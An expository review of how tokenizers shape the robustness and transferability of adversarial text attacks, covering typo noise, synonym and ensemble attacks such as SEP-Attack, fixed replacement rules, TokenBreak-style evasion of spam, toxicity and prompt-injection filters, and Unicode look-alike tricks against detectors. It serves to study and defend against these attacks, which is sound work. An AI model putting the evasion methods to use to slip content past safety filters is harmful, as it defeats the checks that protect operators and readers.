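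The language models provide a better test, and the result is the opposite. Nine of the 18 are Qwen models, which all use the same tokenizer. With 10% of characters replaced, the divergence ranges from 0.241 to 0.363 across all 18 models and from 0.253 to 0.363 across the Qwen models. The CV calculated from these figures is about 5.3% for the whole set and 5.7% for Qwen, so the models that share a tokenizer vary no less than the full set. Two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, one of which had extra training to follow instructions, scored 0.266 and 0.318, a difference of more than 40% of the full range, so later training evidently affects divergence, and model size probably does too.

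A second test used CANINE, a model that reads single characters. One wrong character changes only one of its tokens, so the surrounding text is not re-segmented. After the same contrastive training, CANINE kept 70% of its score with 10% of characters replaced, while BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT kept 49% to 55% (mean 53%). With words missing, all four did about equally well. This is good evidence that re-segmentation causes much of the damage from typos. It does not establish why the damage varies between models, because the test included only one character-level model and so could not compare such models with one another.

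*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) also reports that a model combining bytes and words lost less accuracy than a tokenizer-based one when 10% of the characters in each word were scrambled, randomised or missing. In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026), byte-level versions of subword models handled several kinds of character noise better, but lost some of that advantage in a later stage of training.

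The most convincing test of the spread changes only the arrangement of the errors. Tao and colleagues corrupted a fixed share of the characters, first one at a time and then in runs of up to 12. Longer runs hit fewer words, so fewer words re-segment. The token-edit distance per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36, and the CV across the same nine embedding models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. However, a run of 12 wrong characters resembles word deletion not only in causing less re-segmentation but also in wiping out whole words and leaving the rest intact.

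The amount of re-segmentation poorly predicts which model's score will fall most. The tokenizer of the T5-based embedding model had the largest token-edit distance of the five, 0.86 per token at ε = 0.1, compared with 0.66 to 0.72 for the others. Yet that model's score declined more slowly under character noise than that of any other embedding model. When a word edit and a character edit change the same number of tokens, the word edit moves the model's representation about three times as far, probably because it removes some of the meaning.

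A typo also changes the letters, so it is hard to tell how much harm the new split does alone. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, isolated the effect of the split by leaving the text unchanged and splitting it differently, for example by giving a model "prob" and "able" where its tokenizer would produce "probable". In the open language model OLMo-2, the effect on the internal representations shrank a good deal during training but did not disappear, and unusual splits still changed some answers. Language models therefore learn to treat different splits of the same letters partly alike. This might be one reason why the effect of typos varies less between language models than between the smaller embedding models.

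### One typo in matched models

The fourteen models from Altıntaş and colleagues, identical except for the tokenizer, avoid the problem of related networks. Their benchmark includes typos such as "doctro" for "doctor". These are the splits for eight of the tokenizers, with the share of its accuracy that each model lost on English questions containing typos:

| Tokenizer | Split of "doctro" | Accuracy lost to English typos |
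|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | do, ct, ro | 8% |
| Aya | doct, ro | 10% |
| Tekken | doct, ro | 11% |
| mBERT | doc, tro | 11% |
| ByT5 | d, o, c, t, r, o | 17% |
| GPT-2 | doct, ro | 18% |
| Comma | doc, tro | 20% |
| GPT-4o | doct, ro | 24% |

Four of the tokenizers, from three companies, split the typo the same way. An attacker who had found that "doctro" fools a model with GPT-2's tokenizer could send it to a model with Aya's tokenizer, which would split the word into the same two pieces. Tokenizers with quite different vocabularies can still split a particular misspelling the same way, so a mismatch between the surrogate's and target's tokenizers may stop some edits from transferring but not others.

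The losses do not follow the number of pieces. Llama's tokenizer broke "doctro" into three, and its model did best. But one word can't represent all the typos in the benchmark, and the losses are rough estimates. The English part has 1,180 questions across 42 kinds of change, or about 28 each, so the gap between 8% and 24% could be a difference of only four or five questions.

Reading bytes did not help much in English either. ByT5, which splits text into bytes, lost 17%, slightly more than the 15% average for all fourteen models. When the results also included other languages and other kinds of noise, such as scanning errors and missing spaces, ByT5 lost 18%, level with the best of the fourteen and less than the 22% average. A Turkish example suggests why. Moving one space turns "gün sayısı" (day count) into "güns ayısı", which Llama's tokenizer splits into gü, ns, ay, ısı, while ByT5 receives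 almost the same bytes as before.

Some misspellings cause errors without changing how the text is segmented. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week made six of the fourteen models answer wrongly, although both words are single tokens. Normalization can also matter more than the splitting method. The models lost an average of 53% of their accuracy on text with decorative Unicode letters, such as circled or double-width ones. The model with XGLM's tokenizer lost only 11%, because its pipeline converts most of these characters into plain letters before splitting the text, which gives it the approximate invariance described earlier.

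A misspelling can also produce a token that the model rarely encountered in training. BPE keeps the intermediate products of its merges in the vocabulary. Qwen's tokenizer, for example, has a token "includ", left over from building "include" and "including", that ordinary text seldom produces. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classed between 4% and 10% of the English tokens in six major tokenizers as such leftovers. Typing "asssembly" for "assembly" replaces one familiar token with "ass" and "sembly", and "sembly" is one of these leftovers.

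Sun and colleagues measured the harm by writing 10,000 questions with misspellings designed to trigger these tokens. The F1 score, which measures the overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, fell by 1.78 points for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 0.98 for a 32-billion-parameter one. The researchers then removed the leftovers from the tokenizer, splitting each into smaller pieces and recombining those into more common tokens where possible. The losses shrank to 0.82 and 0.29 points.

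That improvement is smaller than it looks because the scores on the misspelled questions rose by only 0.50 and 0.18 points. Much of the narrowing comes from slightly lower scores on the correctly spelled ones. The original losses were also small for misspellings designed to exploit a known weakness. Still, a model that loses only a point or two on average can fail outright on some questions, and an attacker needs only those. Such failures should transfer poorly to a target model whose tokenizer lacks "sembly" or has it as a common token.

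### From random typos to adversarial ones

Character-level adversarial examples should therefore depend more on the tokenizer than word-level ones. An attacker who searches for a harmful misspelling is searching for harmful fragments, and a target with another tokenizer may receive different fragments. A common synonym reaches both models in much the same form. Changing the tokenizer should thus widen the gap between the base rate and the transfer rate more for misspellings than for synonyms. Tao and colleagues did not test this prediction. Their noise is random, and they treat attacks made against a specific model as a separate subject.

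In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same ordering of edits at low noise levels. With 5% of the text altered, GPT-2's output changed most after character replacement (0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1) and keyboard typos (0.51), and much less after random word replacement (0.21) or synonyms (0.13). They also ran an attack that picked positions at random, used gradients to shortlist 50 replacement tokens for each, and kept the most damaging one. In all six models they tested, these tokens changed the output more than random tokens in the same positions, so the average damage from random edits is a poor guide to the damage a chosen edit can do.

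A bigger problem is that the CV compares how much models lose overall, whereas transfer depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 10 of 100 texts after someone deletes some words. Their curves match whether the ten texts are the same or completely different. The low CV for missing words therefore doesn't guarantee that word-level adversarial examples transfer, and a high CV for typos doesn't mean that character-level examples fail to transfer. Replacing 10% of the characters lowered every embedding model's score by at least 37%, and a harmful enough misspelling may fool two models even though they receive different fragments.

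Yuan and colleagues measured low transfer between word-level and character-level classifiers, but their attacks used only synonyms, so the result cannot show whether typos transfer differently from word substitutions. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) comes closest to testing this directly, by comparing a character-level attack with a word-level one on BERT-style models. Both attacks did considerably worse against a model other than the one they were made for, and neither transferred clearly better.

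That result counts against a large effect but doesn't rule one out. The experiment compared two attacks without isolating the tokenizer, so other differences between the attacks could have hidden the effect. If misspellings are more harmful to models in general and also more dependent on the tokenizer, the two tendencies could cancel out. Separating them would require running both attacks against targets that share the surrogate's tokenizer and against otherwise identical targets that don't.

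## Attacks that work whatever the tokenizer

An attacker who does not know the target's tokenizer can make each adversarial example against several surrogate models that split text differently, and keep the changes that cause errors in most of them. A change that works only because one tokenizer splits a word badly will hardly affect the other surrogates, so the search should tend to drop it.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) developed this approach for images in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They could easily make an image that a second model also got wrong, but an image designed to receive one particular wrong label almost never received that label from another model. When they attacked an ensemble, a group of surrogates treated as one model, many images also received the chosen label from a model outside the group. The approach also worked against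 Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier.

For text, Yuan and colleagues built ensembles from their pool of 63 classifiers. They averaged the members' logits (the raw scores that a classifier gives each label before turning them into probabilities) and attacked the average. Since transfer rates between pairs of models varied so much, the choice of members matters, but there are about 68 million ways to pick six models from 63. They therefore searched for a good set S with a genetic algorithm that maximises

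f(S) = average over targets t of [ max over s in S of r(s, t) ],

where r(s, t) is the transfer rate from s to t and s may not be t itself. (With more than one attack, r is the lowest rate among them.) Suppose a word model transfers to two targets at rates of 0.45 and 0.20, and a character model at 0.25 and 0.40. Together they score (0.45 + 0.40)/2 = 0.425. Two copies of the word model would score only 0.325, so the formula rewards members that cover each other's weak spots.

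The search starts with random sets of models, merges two high-scoring ones, draws a new set from the result, and sometimes swaps one member for another model. It does not select for tokenizers directly, but each of the four six-model ensembles it found, one for each combination of dataset and attack, covered at least three of the four kinds of input (words, characters, both together, and subwords). All four included RoBERTa, though a random set of six would include it about one time in ten. A senior researcher picked other ensembles by hand to vary tokenization, architecture and embeddings, and in most cases these transferred less well than the ones the search found.

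In some cases the ensembles beat the average base rate, which is the transfer rate between two copies of the same model. An attacker can therefore do better with six mixed surrogates than with an exact copy of the target's design, including its tokenizer. The result is slightly inflated, because the search used transfer rates measured on the same models that later served as targets.

A weakness of averaging is that a single model can sharply lower the average over six, and the search may then favour a change that works only on that model. For example, when "depot" replaced "Storage" in the HP headline, the log-likelihood of the correct label fell by 6.38 in one word model and did not fall in another.

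### More surrogates or more varied ones

Beyond six members, each extra model added less to the transfer rate on both datasets and with both attacks. Work on images suggests that there is nothing special about six. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used up to 64 surrogates and found that the success rate grew roughly as

success rate = α log T + C,

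where T is the number of surrogates, and α and C depend on the target and the attack. Every doubling of T adds the same number of points. On this curve the seventh surrogate adds about 22% of what the second added, which would look like a slowdown after six even though the formula never changes. The curve has to flatten eventually, since no success rate exceeds 100%.

The researchers used 64 surrogates with many different architectures but resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so the ensemble varied more in architecture than in preprocessing. They also found that the gradients of many models tend to cancel out when simply averaged, and that a large ensemble needs a method that searches for directions the models share.

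Adding near-identical surrogates may do little to improve transfer. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, trained ten copies of one image classifier from different random starting values. Attacks on one, three, five or seven copies transferred about equally well to the rest. But these attacks worked almost as well on the other copies as on the surrogates, so adding surrogates could have improved transfer only slightly.

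### Replacement rules that need no queries

An ensemble attack still has to search for changes to each text separately. Yuan and colleagues turned the results of such searches into a fixed list of word replacements, one list for each correct label. They went through the training texts, tried every allowed synonym for every word, and recorded how the logits of a six-model ensemble changed. The score for replacing w with v in texts with the correct label y is

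h(y, w→v) = average of [drop in the logit of y + total rise in the logits of the other labels].

To attack a new text, the attacker applies the rules that fit it, from highest-scoring to lowest, until they have changed 30% of the words, the limit here. They need the correct label, which someone who wrote the text would know, and they send nothing to the target until the example is finished.

The researchers also made a list without using any model. It relies on pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often a word occurs with a label than chance would predict. These rules replace words typical of the correct label with words typical of another. The table gives success rates in percent for both lists and for PWWS, which queried each target about 176 times per text on AG News and 98 times on movie reviews:

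| Target | AG News: ensemble rules | AG News: word-count rules | AG News: PWWS | Reviews: ensemble rules | Reviews: word-count rules | Reviews: PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 models | 69.0 | 39.6 | 69.1 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 92.0 |
| LSTM | 75.9 | 45.1 | 64.1 | 95.3 | 87.3 | 95.2 |
| CNN | 75.1 | 39.7 | 76.1 | 89.1 | 84.3 | 93.5 |
| BERT | 33.0 | 19.7 | 33.2 | 58.3 | 45.1 | 78.5 |

On AG News, a fixed list of word-replacement rules did as well as PWWS, which adapts its attack to each target. The comparison is uneven, though, because PWWS stops as soon as the label changes, while the rules get no feedback and keep replacing words up to the limit, so they probably change more of the text. GA, which used more queries than PWWS, did better than the rules on both datasets, reaching 95.8% on movie reviews.

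The 63 targets also include the six models used to derive the rules, and all 63 were trained on the same texts the rules came from. The results therefore support the claim that the rules transfer between tokenizers and architectures, but they don't show whether the rules would work on a classifier trained on other news or reviews.

Yuan and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They applied the new rules to three models from outside the pool. The rules fooled ESIM 72.4% of the time, DecomAtt 73.8% and XLNet 68.4%. TextFooler, a synonym attack that queried each model about 24 times per text, fooled the same models 72.9%, 75.8% and 67.7% of the time.

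XLNet is the most interesting of the three because it is a pretrained transformer with its own subword tokenizer. But the rules came from an ensemble that again included RoBERTa, another pretrained transformer, and not only older kinds of network.

### Changing up to 30% of the words

A 30% limit allows six replacements in a 20-word review. Yuan and colleagues did not ask people whether the altered texts kept their meaning. Some examples that fooled all 63 models change "Nortel Networks" to "Nortel Web" and "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush". These changes are clumsy, but a reader would still assign the news items to the same topics. The rules for positive movie reviews include replacing "average" with "mediocre" and "brilliant" with "brainy", which can weaken the praise.

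*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports a test in which crowdworkers judged individual word substitutions from several attacks. Attacks that took their candidates from a language model did badly unless they also required the new word to be similar to the original, because a word can fit a sentence and still change its meaning. The paper also warns against asking people whether two long documents are similar, because they are likely to say yes without checking the details when only a few words differ.

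The risk of changing the meaning grows with each replacement. If each replacement had an independent 80% chance of keeping the meaning, six would all keep it only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The true figure for the rules is unknown, but a limit of 30% is hard to defend without a human check, especially for sentiment. The risk is probably greater still in language inference, because the correct answer depends on the exact relation between two sentences, which a loose synonym can change.

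Loose synonyms are a particular problem when measuring transfer, because they can make attacks look more independent of the tokenizer than they are. If a replacement actually turns a positive review into a negative one, every competent classifier should change its label, whatever its tokenizer. The text would then count as an adversarial example with perfect transfer, even though no model made a mistake.

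### SEP-Attack

SEP-Attack, the newer ensemble attack by Liu and colleagues, attacks one of five classifiers (BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a CNN) using the other four as surrogates. It draws four varied sets of weights rather than taking a plain average, so that different surrogates dominate in different runs. In each run, it replaces important words with synonyms until the text exceeds the permitted distance from the original, then restores the words that matter least.

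This produces up to 40 candidates for each text. The attack prefers candidates that still fool the surrogates after a few further synonym swaps, on the theory that an example which only just works on the surrogates will probably fail elsewhere. It then tries the best ten on the target. These are the success rates in percent:

| Target | Movie reviews | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
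| BERT | 70.2 | 58.8 | 93.0 | 99.1 |
| LSTM | 78.5 | 63.2 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| CNN | 75.9 | 63.7 | 82.9 | 98.8 |

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, Yuan's replacement rules fooled BERT on 22.4% of the AG News texts and 25.9% of the IMDB reviews. SEP-Attack also fooled Google's commercial sentiment classifier on 75.3% of the Yelp reviews tried and Alibaba's on 64.1%. Its success rates on Yelp were 65.0% against Llama 3, 72.9% against Mistral and 64.4% against GPT-3.5, well above the AG News figures given earlier.

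These rates count an attack as successful if any of its ten candidates works, so they are not transfer rates for single examples. If the candidates succeeded independently, each would need an 8.5% chance of success to produce the 58.8% rate for BERT on AG News. But they are variants of the same text and tend to succeed or fail together, so a typical candidate's success rate is somewhere between 8.5% and 58.8%. Unlike the replacement rules, SEP-Attack requires the target's answers if the attacker wants to know which candidate worked. A spammer might not need to know and could send all ten.

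The models used different tokenizers, but Liu and colleagues mention differences in tokenization only as an obstacle for text attacks and do not measure their effect. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT each use a different subword method, while LSTMs and CNNs of this kind usually take whole words. If the LSTM and CNN in this study did so, each had the other as a surrogate with the same kind of input, but BERT had no surrogate that shared its tokenizer.

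BERT was nevertheless only four or five points harder to fool on AG News, and on Yelp it was easier to fool than the CNN. Synonym attacks can evidently succeed without a surrogate that shares the target's tokenizer. It is unclear how much a matching tokenizer would help, because the targets also differ in pretraining and architecture.

Word substitutions can also change a text's meaning. In one AG News example, SEP-Attack changes "organisation" to "organisms", "jobs" to "tasks" and "employers" to "employing", and BERT's label changes from Business to Sci/Tech. That is an understandable mistake for a text that now mentions "organisms". In a film review, "good" performances become "adequate" ones, which changes the opinion expressed.

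### Predictive cues in the data

Attacks such as these would be hopeless if every model had its own unrelated weaknesses. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain transfer by cues in the training data that many models learn. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f(x) useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

meaning that on average it points towards the correct label. A useful feature is *non-robust* if the changes open to an attacker can destroy that connection. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, including those that people cannot see, so two models trained on similar data are likely to pick up some of the same brittle ones.

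In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. tested whether the faint changes that fool a classifier carry real information about the classes. They altered photographs slightly so that a classifier assigned each one to a wrong class, then relabelled each photograph with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. Yet new models trained on it classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, when the wrong classes were chosen at random. They still scored 43.7% when every class had one fixed wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The faint changes must have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary images.

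To connect this with transfer, the researchers trained five architectures on the version with fixed wrong labels. The architectures that learned most from it were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made using the original classifier.

The experiment used only images, but the definition fits text well if the permitted changes are synonym swaps. One of Yuan's rules for negative reviews replaces "toilet" with "bathroom". By the word-count measure, "toilet" was associated only with negative reviews in the training data and "bathroom" only with positive ones. "Toilet" is therefore a useful cue that a harmless synonym reverses, regardless of how a tokenizer splits the word.

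The word-count rules are the best evidence that such cues still work when the tokenizer changes, because they were built without a classifier or a subword tokenizer. They fooled the 63 models 79.0% of the time on movie reviews and 39.6% on AG News. Some of those successes may come from rare replacements that word models treat as unknown, so BERT's rates of 45.1% and 19.7% are a better guide. Each is more than half the ensemble rules' rate against BERT on the same dataset.

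Cues in the data do not explain every adversarial example. Misspellings that trigger leftover tokens such as "sembly" also cause errors, and tokens that rare are very unlikely to have become predictive cues. Ilyas and colleagues allow for such cases, citing work by Nakkiran, who constructed image changes that fooled a classifier but did not transfer, and new classifiers could learn nothing useful from them. On this account, attacks that replace common words should transfer between tokenizers much better than attacks that exploit rare fragments.

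### Gradients over different vocabularies

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer geometrically. Let gₛ and gₜ be the gradients of the surrogate's and target's losses with respect to the same input. An attacker who may move the input a distance ε moves it in the direction of gₛ. For a small step, the target's loss then rises by about

ε × ‖gₜ‖ × cos θ,

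where ‖gₜ‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the attack does as much harm as one made on the target itself. If they are at right angles, it does almost none. Like the correction for the base rate, the formula separates the target's general sensitivity from how well the surrogate matches it.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and Android malware. When two models' gradients aligned more closely, the changes that fooled them were more similar, and a transfer attack came closer to doing as much damage as a direct one. Attacks built on simpler, smoother surrogates generally transferred better than those built on complex ones. In all these tests, the surrogate and target took the same pixels or the same list of app properties as input, and the researchers explicitly assume that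 the attacker knows this representation.

That assumption fails when two text models use different tokenizers. A text model's gradient is taken with respect to the lists of numbers that represent its tokens. If one model receives "lower" as one token and another receives "low" and "er", their gradients have different lengths and their entries refer to different things, so the angle θ between them is undefined.

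A shared vocabulary would not be enough either, since two models can store the same information along different internal axes. Gupta and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Take a model f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input and w is a list of weights. A second model has the same representation rotated at random, with its weights rotated to match, so both give the same answer to every input. Any change to the raw input transfers perfectly. But if the attacker adds the best change directly to the first model's representation and then adds the same numbers to the second's, the harm to the second, as a fraction of the harm to the first, has an average of zero and a typical size of about

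√(2/(πH)),

where H is the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions, as in the basic version of BERT, that is about 3%.

In their image classifiers, too, attacks on the raw pixels transferred, while attacks on internal layers mostly did not, with the first layer a partial exception. An attacker can use one model's gradients to choose a text edit, but the two models share only the edited text.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) suggests why raw inputs should have similar effects on separately trained models. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and changing one disturbs others. Correlations in the data influence which features overlap. In small artificial networks, attacks transferred between training runs 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated,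 33% when they were correlated in pairs, and 98% when one pattern linked them all. Rotating the whole arrangement of directions did not change the best attack on the input.

On this account, unlike that of Ilyas and colleagues, a cue need not be brittle in itself. The same cue can be safe in one network and easy to exploit in another, depending on what it overlaps with. A new tokenizer would change some correlations. If it splits "lower" into "low" and "er", for example, these become separate inputs that often occur together. But words that tend to share a sentence would still do so, so transfer might weaken without disappearing. The experiment does not test this, because its artificial networks all received the same kind of input.

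Gradient alignment can be adapted to different tokenizers by comparing the effects of edits to the raw text. One would apply the same edits to both models' inputs, record how much each edit raises each model's loss, and calculate the correlation. The eight replacements for "Storage" in the HP headline are a very small version of this test. "Depot" was very damaging to most of the word models, but it lowered the log-likelihood of the correct label by at most 0.01 in the three BERT-family models.

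## When a text filter and its reader split words differently

The attacks in the last section were meant to fool as many models as possible. A spammer instead needs a message that fools the filter but not the reader, which puts it in the exploitable region described in the first section. If the reader can't understand the message, the filter's error does no harm.

A filter's failure rate on altered texts can overstate the danger, because readers may not understand every text that gets through. Suppose 50% of altered messages get past a filter, and readers understand 80% of altered messages. The share that get past the filter and are also understood could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. It is probably towards the lower end if heavy alterations confuse both the filter and the reader. Measuring it requires testing the filter and readers on the same texts.

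The reader of spam or abuse is usually a person, but filters also screen text on its way to language models, for example to catch prompt injections, which are instructions meant to make a model do something its operator does not want. The language model has its own tokenizer, so its ability to interpret an altered message depends partly on how well it handles words split in unfamiliar ways.

### Reading words in unfamiliar pieces

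Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, measured this by leaving the text alone and changing only the split. They gave three language models questions from 20 benchmarks, first with the tokenizer's usual split, then with a random finer one, and then as single characters. These are the scores on six of the benchmarks, in that order:

| Task | Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | OLMo-2 7B |
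|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-C) | 86.4 / 84.6 / 83.8 | 76.2 / 62.1 / 53.8 | 77.0 / 39.6 / 32.4 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 71.7 / 68.0 / 64.4 | 68.2 / 56.6 / 44.2 | 59.5 / 43.2 / 30.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 70.0 / 69.0 / 66.2 | 76.6 / 66.8 / 63.0 | 70.0 / 47.8 / 35.2 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.3 / 81.2 / 78.8 | 82.0 / 70.3 / 66.0 | 73.9 / 50.8 / 38.1 |
| Questions about a passage (DROP) | 88.2 / 87.4 / 88.2 | 88.8 / 88.2 / 83.8 | 77.0 / 71.4 / 69.4 |
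| Pronoun puzzles (Winograd) | 72.4 / 55.6 / 45.8 | 74.4 / 65.0 / 61.4 | 72.4 / 63.8 / 53.4 |

Across all 20 benchmarks, Qwen kept 93.4% of its usual score with random splits, Llama 87.7% and OLMo 73.1%. With single characters they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Results were worse on some benchmarks. For example, Qwen with single characters did no better than guessing on the pronoun puzzles, where a model has to work out which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. The more accurate models were also more robust, so larger and newer readers may well cope better than these, though three models are not much evidence.

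A further test suggests that the models can identify an oddly split word but treat the split much like a typo. Llama repeated 92% of oddly split words correctly. But when it had to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but oddly split, it was right only 55.8% of the time, hardly better than chance.

However, the letters in these tests were all correct. Someone who sends text to a model can normally change only the letters and cannot choose the split directly. Changing letters can destroy information that a new split preserves, so these models would probably read text with changed letters less well than the table suggests.

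Models also handle unusual splits less well outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama-3.1 lost 23.8% of its score on average, Qwen3 8B 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B 9.9%. On one benchmark they repeated the test with splits about as long as the usual split, and most of the loss remained, so longer inputs cannot be the main cause. When a model reads unusual splits poorly, attackers have fewer splits to exploit, but this helps the defender little because a filter built on a similar model would presumably read them poorly too.

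### A test of nine filters

Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025), in *TokenBreak*, tested nine classifiers and found that filters with BPE and WordPiece tokenizers missed some altered texts that filters with Unigram tokenizers caught. They recommend Unigram as the best defence against their attack, and it may be, but the design of the test does not support a broader claim.

The nine classifiers covered three tasks (detecting prompt injection, spam and toxic comments), with one model for each combination of task and tokenizer, so a single unusually fragile or robust model could determine the result for its combination. The tokenizer also varied with the model family. The BPE filters were all RoBERTa models, the WordPiece filters were BERT or DistilBERT, and the Unigram filters were DeBERTa-v2 or XLM-RoBERTa. These families also differ in pretraining, the same problem that made BERT's resistance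 hard to explain in the experiment with 63 classifiers.

Schulz and colleagues calculated the failure rates using only texts that a filter had caught before the alteration. The Unigram filter for prompt injection caught just 35.6% of the unaltered samples, compared with 62.2% for the BPE filter and 58.8% for the WordPiece one. Its failure rate therefore excludes the 64.4% of samples that it missed even without alteration. The samples it did catch were probably the most blatant, and so the hardest to disguise.

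The researchers attacked each filter directly and used only one kind of alteration, so their results don't show whether text that gets past one filter would also get past another. They also gave very little evidence about readers, showing only how one small language model, with 600 million parameters, responded to two altered prompts, and printing a few altered messages to show that people could read them. They did not measure how many of the texts that got past a filter were still understandable, so the size of the exploitable region is unknown for all nine filters.

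Results from the matched language models of Altıntaş and colleagues count against the idea that Unigram is safer in general. On English text with typos, scanning errors and similar noise, the model with XGLM's Unigram tokenizer lost 12% of its accuracy, the WordPiece model lost 18%, and the nine BPE models lost between 11% and 19%. In the other languages, the Unigram model lost 22%, in the middle of the BPE range of 18% to 25%. Nobody had optimised this noise against the models, so an attack could produce a different ranking.

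### Splitting the text with a second tokenizer first

A filter learns its task with one tokenizer, and replacing that tokenizer normally means retraining the filter. Schulz and colleagues tried to avoid retraining by first splitting the incoming text with a Unigram tokenizer. If a piece is in the filter's own vocabulary, the filter receives the number for that piece. Otherwise, the filter's own tokenizer splits the piece further. A BPE filter with both "nano" and "technology" in its vocabulary could then receive "nanotechnology" as those two words, instead of the fragments that BPE produced in the first section.

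The mean failure rate of the six BPE and WordPiece filters fell from 33.09% to 12.63%. Most of the improvement came from the WordPiece filters, whose failures fell by about two-thirds, compared with only about a quarter for the BPE filters. The BPE spam filter's failure rate hardly changed, falling from 4.28% to 4.08%.

These figures cover only harmful texts, so the effect on false alarms is unknown. There is good reason to worry about it, because this arrangement also splits ordinary words in ways the filter was not trained on. Instruction-tuned language models handle that fairly well, but a small classifier may not, and rare names and technical terms are the most likely to be split in unfamiliar ways. A developer would need to test the modified filter on a large sample of harmless messages before using it.

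It is also unclear whether the researchers repeated the attack against the modified filters or only resubmitted the texts that had fooled the original ones. An attacker who can query the modified filter sees the output of the whole pipeline, including the second tokenizer, and can search for texts that fool it.

### Unicode normalization

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, can often represent the same text in more than one way. For example, "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Normalization converts such variants to one form before the tokenizer runs. If it fully undoes an attacker's change, then p(x′) = p(x) and the attack fails with any tokenizer.

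Of the standard forms of Unicode normalization, NFC combines letters with their accents and changes little else. NFKC also converts circled, full-width and superscript characters to plain ones. This catches more disguised text but loses information, since 10² becomes 102. The Unicode Consortium considers NFKC most appropriate for restricted uses such as identifiers. XGLM's tokenizer is robust to decorative letters because it applies NFKC, but this also prevents the model from writing them.

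NFKC does not convert look-alike letters from other alphabets, because a Cyrillic "о" is a separate letter and not a variant of the Latin one. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tests look-alike letters against a detector meant to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a text. They got machine-written text past the detector 41% of the time. Applying NFKC left the rate at 41%, while applying a table that maps look-alikes to Latin letters reduced it to 2%. The detector was poor (it labelled 76.3% of human-written research abstracts as machine-written), but the comparison between the two remedies holds.

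A larger table of look-alike characters is not necessarily better. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) comes with a list of some 6,500 look-alikes. The blogger paultendo points out in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that this list is meant for detecting suspicious text, not for rewriting it. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compares the full list with a shorter, hand-picked table on nine detectors of machine-written text. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters and the short table 61.8%. Yet the full list did not restore detection, and it made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more human writing, while the short table did this to none. One likely reason is that the full list also rewrites plain English, for instance turning "modern" into "rnodern" because it maps "m" to "rn".

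Normalization can do more harm in other languages. A filter that always maps Cyrillic letters to their Latin lookalikes turns the Russian word "сор" (litter) into "cop". Stripping accents turns the Spanish "año" (year) into "ano" (anus), which a toxicity filter could flag. Invisible characters also have legitimate uses. Farsi uses them to control how letters join, and *Institutional Books* (2026) notes that zero-width spaces mark possible line breaks in languages written without spaces, such as Thai and Khmer. A sensible filter would apply such rules only where they fit the language, for example to a single Cyrillic letter inside an otherwise Latin word.

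The timing of normalization also matters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector that originally normalized both its training data and the texts it classified. Normalizing the training data removed the altered examples that the detector was supposed to learn from. The final version trains on raw text and normalizes only the texts it classifies.

Developers can limit the damage by normalizing only a copy. *Institutional Books*, a project that cleans up scanned books, uses aggressive normalization only to check whether two passages match, and never stores or shows the result. A filter could likewise classify a normalized copy and deliver the original, but the reader would then receive details that the filter never checked. The operator of a language model can avoid this by sending the model the normalized text, though this will damage some formulas and Farsi words. Doing the same for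 human readers would mean rewriting people's messages.

### Training on noise and on different splits

A developer can also train the filter to tolerate noisy input instead of cleaning it. Tao and colleagues tried this with language models. With 10% of characters replaced, training on text with character noise reduced the divergence between a model's outputs on clean and noisy text from 0.30 to 0.17. Training on text with word noise also reduced it to 0.17, so the benefit may not depend much on training with the same kind of noise that appears in the input.

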